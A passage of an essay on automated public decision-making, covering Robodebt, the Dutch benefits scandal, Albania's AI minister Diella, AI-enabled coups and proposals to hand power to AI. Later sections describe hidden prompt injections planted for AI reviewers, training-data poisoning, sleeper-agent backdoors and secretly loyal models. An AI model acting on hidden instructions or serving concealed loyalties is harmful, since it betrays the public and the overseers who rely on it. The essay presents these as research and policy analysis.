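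The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Several people had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes wanted governments that automate decisions to publish their rules, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review, and she proposed a body to audit such systems. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, part of a settlement worth A$548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The government expects to pay them before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

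### Childcare benefits and exam grades

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to blame on a lack of human review than Robodebt, whose designers tried to remove people from the process. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model the authority used from 2013 to decide which applications to check. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but had no information about why they had scored so highly.

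The officials then interpreted the law so harshly that a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs might have to repay all €10,000. Judges accepted this interpretation for years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't act on the memo.

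The algorithm only selected people for checks, while officials and judges imposed the ruinous debts. If the authority had chosen parents at random, it would have discriminated less, but many families would still have faced such debts over a missing receipt. Thousands of human decisions can therefore contain the same mistake when everyone follows the same interpretation of a law. The algorithm was separate from SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020.

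Two members of parliament, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a lawyer for some of the parents brought the scandal to an end. The highest administrative court abandoned the harsh interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, legislators and judges had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

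England withdrew its 2020 exam grades much faster. The government had cancelled exams because of COVID-19, so teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. An outstanding student could find it very hard to get a top grade if nobody at their school had recently earned one. The algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' A-level predictions. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they had more classes of that size.

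Students received their results on 13 August, protests followed, and the government withdrew the algorithm's reductions on 17 August. Because the results had all come out on the same day, students and teachers could compare them and see a pattern. Robodebt letters reached people separately, and many recipients must have assumed that the mistake was their own. The teachers' grades that replaced the reduced ones also had a shared error, because teachers tended to be optimistic. The proportion of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent.

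In all three cases, the pressure that ended the practice came mainly from outside the office using it. Reviewers may have corrected individual decisions before then, but they couldn't change the rule.

### How well people check machines

Governments were relying on human review long before there was good evidence that it worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee public algorithms. He found that people mostly couldn't do what these policies expected of them. He argued that the policies also did harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use. Green wanted agencies to adopt an algorithm only after producing evidence that the proposed oversight works.

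Much of the difficulty comes from automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A welfare officer makes an error of commission when she confirms a false debt, and one of omission when she overlooks a family in need because the system gave it a low priority. Danaher doubted that people could usefully review a system they can't interpret, but automation bias can also affect people who are able to check the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that attributes the bias partly to limited attention, since people check less when they have a lot to do. According to the paper, language models are likely to make the problem worse, because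 fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

Recent experiments suggest that this danger is real. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. One group could consult the model's ordinary advice, and the other could consult advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. The first group's diagnoses scored 85 per cent for accuracy and the second group's 73 per cent. The trial was small and had no group working without advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

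Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. People let more mistakes through when correcting them took extra work. Those sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it. An office that makes its staff write a page of reasons each time they disagree with the machine, but nothing when they agree, should expect them to agree too often.

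Letting reviewers do their own research may not solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. In one, people who searched the internet became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall.

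Other evidence is more encouraging. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had good reason to finish quickly. The effect was much weaker or absent among experts doing something like their normal work. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's.

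We therefore can't assume that every reviewer simply approves what the software recommends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether people are accountable for their decisions. Expertise probably helps, although Qazi's doctors were experts too. The comparison with human advice is only slightly reassuring, since officials may also trust human experts too much.

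Some changes seem to reduce the bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the machine's answer. Explanations help if they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, but otherwise they can increase people's trust without improving their judgement. An explanation of a supposed debt should therefore show the payslips for each fortnight, which an officer can check quickly, rather than describe the system's methods.

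A reviewer who overrules the machine can still add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer corrects 20 of them. If she also overrules 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 29 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 59. To improve on the system's decisions, she needs information that the system lacks, such as what the claimant told her on the phone.

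### Who is responsible?

Even a reviewer who catches few mistakes may seem useful, because somebody has to answer for the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn could leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what they do only if they know roughly what they are doing and have some control over it. But the makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour, and its operators may be unable to control it. The machine itself can't feel guilt or suffer punishment in any ordinary sense. If such a machine cut off a disabled man's benefits for no good reason, he would be seriously wronged, but on Matthias's argument it might be nobody's fault.

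One way to close the gap is to decide in advance who is responsible. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), writing about autonomous weapons, proposed that a senior person could voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever a machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious post. Legal systems already do something similar when they make a company pay for damage from a dangerous activity even if the company took every precaution. A minister who had to accept responsibility for a system before it went into use would also have a strong reason to ask how often the system was wrong.

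This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A government can promise to compensate everyone its system harms, without requiring them to prove that any official was careless. But signing a form doesn't make someone guilty of an error she could neither foresee nor prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a system she barely controls. A junior official who approves hundreds of files a day could easily end up in that position, while the people who bought the system and set her quota escape blame.

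A better arrangement would give responsibility to someone who has real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests of such control. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, and tracing requires that the behaviour lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An official who decides whether to use a system, receives its error figures and can switch it off may meet the second test, but the junior official with a pile of files does not.

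Robodebt had no responsibility gap of Matthias's kind, since anyone could understand averaging and officials had written advice against it. It was still hard to hold individuals responsible. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), and NACC's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. The inquiry had found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet, allowed his colleagues to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry. NACC cleared him because it judged that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, NACC did not refer the two people it found corrupt for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime.

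Dividing a decision among many people can therefore leave no one responsible for it, just as delegating it to a machine can. If the Cabinet submission had named one person who had to confirm that averaging was lawful and accurate, that person would have found it much harder to ignore the 2014 advice.

### When review works

A reviewer needs enough time to think about each case. An official who has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims they refused with the help of software. Nobody can examine a medical claim in that time, though Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

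Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. The Dutch officials saw a high risk score without the reasons for it, and Robodebt staff reportedly couldn't use evidence already on file. A reviewer who phoned the claimant or her employer could have learned in minutes that she had worked only half the year.

Human reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm in practice, and doing so must not harm them. From 2014, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, found that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and thought the computer was objective. The algorithm may have been right in most of the cases they left unchanged, but their agreement isn't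 good evidence of that because they were afraid to disagree.

Managers can test whether review is working. Airports test luggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. A welfare office could put files with known mistakes into its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. It should also include correct decisions and count how many they wrongly reverse. If reviewers approve most of the faulty files, the office should give them fewer cases or better information, or stop using the system for those decisions.

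These conditions would help reviewers correct individual cases, but to catch a bad rule, someone also has to look at many cases together. An auditor who recalculated three randomly chosen Robodebt debts by hand would almost certainly have found an error. If 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the correct amount, the chance that all three would match is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Human Services had done a much better check in 2014 and went ahead with the scheme anyway. Audit results should therefore also go to someone outside the department who can suspend the rule for everyone and whose budget doesn't depend on the savings.

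## Who controls a machine in office?

The officials who kept Robodebt going had careers to protect and savings to deliver. A machine has neither, and some politicians argue that this would make it more honest than any human official. Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, made this argument in a New York Times interview in January 2026. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it isn't easy to deal with everyone fairly.

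### Can anyone bribe a machine?

Rama is right about the software itself. A program that scores bids for a contract can't gain from a bribe and has no relatives to favor. Issuing permits automatically through a website removes a clerk's opportunity to take €50 to speed one up. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, Albania's online services have already ended an old practice of bribing officials for quick documents and appointments.

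Public contracts are harder to protect, because someone has to decide what makes one bid better than another. Suppose two firms offer to build a flood wall. Firm A asks for £10 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for £12 million and scores 90. The lower bid gets 100 points for price and the higher bid gets proportionally fewer, so B gets 10/12 of 100, or about 83. If price counts for 60 per cent of the total, A wins by 88 points to 86. If price counts for half, B wins by about 87 to 85. A firm that can get an official to change the weighting can therefore win without tampering with the machine. It could also have the official write a specification that only its own product meets, and a machine that applied the rules correctly would then choose that product.

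Putting every decision in one system can make corruption easier. Suppose a firm wants 40 contracts, each awarded by a different official, and each official it approaches has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports the firm is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. If one program awards all 40 contracts, the firm has to corrupt only the person who can change the program. If that person is as likely to report it as each official was, the firm has a 90 per cent chance of not being reported.

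Bidders may also be able to influence a language model directly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. A company could hide a similar instruction in its bid. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but nobody has made a model that does so reliably.

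Software has one advantage over a corrupt official. If the office records every change and lets outsiders rerun old tenders, an auditor can see that someone altered the weighting the day before the deadline, whereas a private conversation with an official leaves no such record. But the people who run the software usually decide whether to keep those records and who may see them.

### Albania's AI minister

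Albania has come closest to putting Rama's argument into practice. Its AI minister, Diella, began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched it in January 2025 and, according to Anticor.world (2025), built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Users saw a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha.

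On 11 September 2025, Rama presented Diella to his Socialist Party as a member of his new cabinet. Law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), quotes his promise that Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of ...". The Tirana Times (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement and be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Other reports said it would choose the winner of every government tender.

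A week later the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave it his speaking time, since a presidential decree had made him responsible for Diella. The avatar claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests, and also to be hurt that people had called it unconstitutional. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

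In the speech, Rama answered his critics through a figure they couldn't question. He has been fairly open that Diella serves his side. In Berlin that October, he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. According to Ta Nea, he also joked that Diella is his daughter and very loyal to her father.

### What powers it has

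Diella has never legally been a minister. The decree of 12 September 2025 that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but it gave the software no office. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these provisions. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and bypassed the constitution's rules for appointing ministers.

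The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court stated that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, published on 9 November, it described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality that processes data in public procurement, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court said that the body or official to whom the law gave a power remains responsible for anything done with AI in using it, and can't use the technology as an excuse. It also wanted a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend them if someone might have manipulated the data.

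The opposition lost the case but got much of what it wanted. The court held that it had no grounds to review the provisions, partly because Diella wasn't an official whose appointment it could examine, so it never decided whether the president had been entitled to create a "virtual minister". *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down.

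In practice, Diella has mostly kept doing its old job. In a video for the government, reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed to have had more than 3 million interactions with the public and helped issue over 160,000 documents, which are the government's own figures. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that people can now obtain 19 services by speaking to it. That is probably useful, especially for older people who struggle with online forms, but it has little to do with choosing contractors.

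The same video presented procurement reform as a new task for Diella. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj had seen no public evidence that Diella was making decisions autonomously. Six months later the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, Diella has at most supplied information, and officials still award the contracts.

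Rama's own claims have become more modest. He has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement, and Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. If the government keeps that promise, it will do more against corruption than it did by making Diella a minister. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, in which he said that Albania hadn't created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines and that no machine carries democratic legitimacy. He said every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account.

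This is a good standard, but Albania doesn't clearly meet it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that same month that Diella had no staff or budget, and that no named person was legally responsible for its actions. The decree suggests that Rama himself is responsible. But a prime minister can't examine every bid, so a company that lost a contract would need the name of the official who set the criteria and approved the result.

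### The investigation and the lawsuit

In December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption placed the director of AKSHI and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on the journalists' network OCCRP, reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of over €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

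By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them, and the investigation was continuing. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and no evidence has emerged that anyone tampered with the system. A story that Diella itself had taken bribes came from Newsbar, a Croatian satirical site. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that the speaker of Russia's parliament repeated it as fact at a meeting that Vladimir Putin attended.

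Even so, the case is awkward for Rama's argument because, if the allegations are true, the people in charge of the supposedly incorruptible minister were themselves corrupt. A *New York Times* article carried by Alfapress raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption or rely on inaccurate data. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, said that only time would tell, but noted that the government had not interfered with the investigation. That restraint matters because the prosecutors who uncovered the alleged scheme, who have legal independence and the power to arrest, have so far done more to clean up Albanian tenders than Diella has.

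Anila Bisha's complaint is about consent. She signed a contract in December 2024 that, according to her court filing, allowed AKSHI to use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody told her that the assistant would become a minister, and that she found out while watching Rama present his cabinet on television. She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped make the avatar, and Rama himself for €1 million. The government says her claim has no basis. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the main case to go ahead.

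The actress whose face Albania uses for Diella, its AI minister, had signed a contract for an assistant that explains forms. The government soon used the same face for an avatar that defended it in parliament. Strangers now call her "Minister Diella", and she gets some of the blame for the avatar's speeches, although she has had no say over them.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a lesser title than Albania did, but possibly more influence. In April 2025 its cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in lawmaking. The Financial Times reported that the government planned to combine federal and local laws with court judgments and public-service data. The system would track how laws affect people and the economy, and regularly suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen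 Business School, told the newspaper that the government seemed to want to turn AI into a kind of co-legislator.

Two months later Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies, and analyse decisions as the boards made them. An advisory member has no vote, so ministers formally remain in charge.

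A system that proposes amendments has much influence over what ministers discuss, as does the official who prepares a council's papers. In a democracy, an elected parliament and opposition parties could examine its proposals. The Emirates is a federation of monarchies without political parties, and its Federal National Council can advise on laws but can't block them. The rulers' own officials would therefore set up the adviser, hear its advice and judge whether the advice was good. Outsiders can't easily find out what the adviser has recommended or how often the cabinet has agreed.

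A research institute in Abu Dhabi develops a family of language models called Falcon, which gives the Emirates some protection from foreign suppliers. But building the technology at home doesn't spread control more widely. The chairman of G42, the country's best-known AI company, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother.

### Two candidates for a chatbot

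In 2024 two men tried to get a chatbot elected to office. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a bot called VIC make all the decisions. He would attend meetings and sign papers as its "meat puppet". He got the idea after the city refused his request for public records. He believed an AI would have known the law better.

Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a human voter could run for office, and local officials put Miller on the ballot under his own name. VIC ran on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI took action against VIC for breaking the company's ban on political campaigning, but Miller kept campaigning. He won 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary. If he had become mayor, OpenAI, a California company, could have removed the city's decision-maker without asking anyone in Cheyenne.

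Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion that July with an avatar called AI Steve. Residents could talk to it at any hour and suggest policies. A panel of local volunteers would score the suggestions, and Endacott promised to vote for those that most of the panel supported, even if he disagreed. Unlike Miller's bot, AI Steve was meant to collect opinions, so participants would have decided more than the software did. But Endacott also chaired the company that built AI Steve. The company would have turned thousands of conversations into a short list of policies, and its wording could have changed the result.

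He came last with 179 votes. About half of the Europeans in one survey approved of giving an AI seats in parliament, but very few people voted for either man. Both were unknown outsiders, so their results are weak evidence of how a well-known candidate with the same idea would do.

Voters in both places could have elected only a man who promised to obey a machine, not the machine itself, and no law would have required him to keep that promise. He could also have kept asking VIC until it gave an answer he liked, then told residents that the machine had decided.

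### Who gets the control, and who gets the blame

When a government puts a machine in office, whoever supplies the machine's model, data and instructions controls it. A company that supplies the model can update it, restrict what it will do or withdraw it. In *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Denis Jukni points out that a state can use AI extensively while foreign companies control the models, processors and cloud services it relies on. He doesn't think a country as small as Albania could build all of this itself, but he thinks it could learn to audit algorithms, manage its own data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

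Someone who controls the data can change a model's decisions without access to the model itself. If an official deletes the records of a builder's collapsed walls, a model that works correctly will still rate the builder as reliable. Outsiders may be able to plant data too. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and rigging a tender this way would probably be much harder.

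A system's instructions are the easiest part to change. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that its standing instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without approval. One person with the right access had changed the answers that millions of people could get. The public learned about the change only because users got Grok to reveal its instructions. A procurement system might never reveal its instructions to anyone outside the ministry.

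The machine is often blamed even though these people control it. When the British government withdrew its exam grades in 2020, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But his education secretary had instructed the regulator to keep grades roughly in line with earlier years, and the algorithm did this. An algorithm is convenient to blame because it can't object that it was following instructions. This is different from Matthias's responsibility gap, because the software did what its owners asked.

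In *Democracy's Discontent* (Archibugi, Calloni and colleagues, 2026), Marina Calloni proposes the word "sophocracy" for a larger version of this arrangement, in which machines appear to be in charge but the people who design and control them actually govern. These people justify their power by claiming superior knowledge, as Plato's guardians did, but their knowledge comes from computer systems they own. The description fits a machine in office well, but Calloni also applies it much more widely, to how digital systems shape what people can know or imagine, and that claim is harder to test. Newspapers still investigate technology companies, and Albania's courts and prosecutors examined both Diella and the agency behind it.

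### Seizing power without accomplices

If AI systems came to do most of the work of governments and armies, the people who controlled them might be able to seize the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They begin with an old obstacle to tyranny, which is that a usurper needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and they can refuse.

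Such refusals mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops moved slowly and avoided using force, and legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law within hours. Robots that obeyed the president would not have held back in this way.

The simplest danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe is that a head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow only his orders, until he no longer needed anyone who might refuse. He could do it openly and gradually, claiming at each step that he was saving money or, as in Albania, fighting corruption.

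Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. A company's chief executive, or a spy inside the company, could train a model to behave normally while covertly serving one person. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty to them, and governments might install those successors in ministries and weapons. The conspirators wouldn't need to control every system, since in past coups a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of the way.

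A small group could also gain exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has. This might happen if one company used AI to speed up its research and moved far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders, or a few politicians working with them, could then use thousands of copies of the system to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, while anyone who might try to stop them would have only weaker tools.

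The analysis holds only if future systems can replace soldiers and administrators. Exclusive access depends on one developer getting a long lead, so close competition would make it less likely. A would-be dictator would also have to trust that the machines were loyal to him, which might be hard to check.

Some evidence already suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Responding to a stated year is far simpler than staying loyal to a person as the political situation changes, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a harmful instruction.

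Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt and publish rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and to have outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They would give several independent institutions access to the most powerful systems so that no group has a monopoly. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person command enough of it to seize power. They also want both legislatures and executives to have the expertise to oversee the leading AI projects, and they advise against merging those projects into one unless really necessary.

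Some of these safeguards conflict with other aims. Wider access reduces the risk of a monopoly but gives more people the chance to steal or misuse a dangerous system. Sharing the system with a few institutions that can watch one another, such as a legislature and a court, seems a sensible compromise. A rule against helping with coups works only if the model can recognise a coup, and a president who is breaking the constitution will usually claim to be defending it. If the company that makes the model decides such cases, it gains a veto over an elected government. This is a good reason for legislators to debate the rule in public before anybody has to apply it.

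Audits for hidden loyalties need unusually good access. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. Albania uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's service, so its auditors would have much the same access as the fourth team. They could rerun old tenders with the companies' names swapped. This would reveal a crude preference for one bidder, but not a preference that appears only when a bid contains a secret phrase.

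## Proposals to hand the largest decisions to advanced AI

Rama's main argument for Diella was that nobody could bribe it. Some writers expect future systems to be wiser and kinder than any human, and want people to let them make most important decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes probably the strongest recent case for this. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which also produced the study of AI-enabled coups. He doesn't want to hand power to today's systems, and he is more concerned with whether people should hand over power than with when.

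### The case for a handover

He argues that AI could make better decisions than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Developers can build an AI to be honest and compassionate, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. He thinks current models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the office. Future governments may also face very hard questions, such as how to divide resources in space. If technology changes fast enough, they may have to answer some of these questions faster than any human can think.

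He wants an AI that would work out what is right and change its values in response to good arguments, rather than preserve the values people hold now. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and he is suspicious of the idea that ours is an exception. His examples of errors we may be making are indifference to the suffering of wild animals and neglect of "digital minds", meaning conscious computer programs, if those are possible.

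He then compares three futures. In the best one, moral truths exist and the AI acts on them. In the second, there are no such truths, and the AI acts on a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, nobody steers towards any particular values. He guesses that the second future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second.

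The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one is, by these guesses, worth less than 1, so a 2 per cent chance of the best would be worth more than the certainty of carrying on as we are, even if the other 98 per cent of outcomes were worth nothing. Someone who thinks a free and decent human world already contains much of what matters would value the unguided future far more highly, and the gamble would look reckless. It would also look worse if some failures were terrible rather than worthless, which one of his own examples makes likely. He observes that a future that is ideal under one leading theory about population could be actively bad under another, which is a reason to fear an AI that confidently picks the wrong theory.

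### Conditions and political forms

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to an AI. There must be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden hostile aims, either from its conduct when it could have misbehaved or from research into its internal workings. It must be very good at philosophy, willing to keep revising its values, and stable enough not to change them without good reason. It must be far more intelligent than people. It must have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and people must have consulted it on major decisions for a period.

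All six conditions concern the AI, and none specifies who would judge whether it meets them. A company selling the system or a government expecting to control it would be a poor judge. To prevent anyone from seizing power this way, he suggests an international project to build the AI, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan before governments follow it. But current models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be less reassuring than if they had reached it independently.

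In a later interview, according to notes that Forethought published, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed three political forms a handover could take. People could elect AI representatives, perhaps even a "President Claude", they could extend political rights to digital minds, or human control could fade as AI systems took over more and more work.

An elected AI would be the easiest of these to reconcile with democracy, because voters could replace it. In the essay he compares the whole idea to representative government, in which citizens already let others decide for them, but the comparison holds only as long as elections continue.

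Votes for digital minds would be a much bigger change. If conscious programs came to vastly outnumber people, he argues, refusing them the vote would exclude most of the population, so liberal principles would favour giving it to them. They would then make nearly all the decisions. But programs are easy to copy. If a country had 50 million human voters and a company ran 60 million copies of a program that favoured its interests, the company would win every election. When a reader commenting on Forethought's website raised this danger, he replied that AIs under the influence of large companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so he wasn't proposing to empower them. Somebody would then have to certify the virtue of 60 million voters, and Kogelmann doubted that an exam could certify virtue even in humans.

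His arguments about voting are also in tension. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, which is why he thinks people would lose little by giving it up. But if that is right, lacking a vote wouldn't in itself wrong digital minds either. They would need protection from cruelty, which the law can give to children and animals without letting them vote.

### If the AI really were wiser

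Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people.

Several objections would fail against this AI. Kogelmann's worry about voters who hide their motives would disappear, because the AI has good motives by assumption. Condorcet and Landemore gave reasons to expect groups to outperform a wise individual, but this AI outperforms groups too. Estlund's suspicion that educated voters share some harmful bias would not apply. His question about what makes the expert the boss is harder to dismiss, because he accepted from the start that some people know better than others.

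Donahue has a different objection, which he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy. He argues that a people needs an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, and that it can't build one if someone else makes its political decisions. He is concerned with what a people achieves together rather than with individual achievements.

The British campaign against the slave trade is a good test of these proposals. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, and many families gave up West Indian sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If a wise AI had issued the same ban, the British public would have had no part in it. This loss differs from the one Mill feared, that people under a good despot would stop using their minds. It also differs from Lechterman's concern that people should be able to see their laws as their own work, because people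 can also make wicked laws.

Yet between those petitions and the ban, British ships carried several hundred thousand more Africans into slavery. An AI that had acted in 1792 would have spared them, and it is hard to imagine telling them that Britain's moral achievement justified the delay. That achievement was also largely a matter of stopping a wrong Britain was itself committing. Donahue's objection therefore can't justify leaving a grave injustice in place so that people can overcome it. It has more force when the AI would decide only slightly better, or when the people who make a mistake also suffer its consequences, as when a city argues about how to share the cost of its own flood wall.

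The AI might understand this and leave some moral questions to the public. That would preserve some opportunity for achievement, but people would be acting with permission that their ruler could withdraw.

### A kind master

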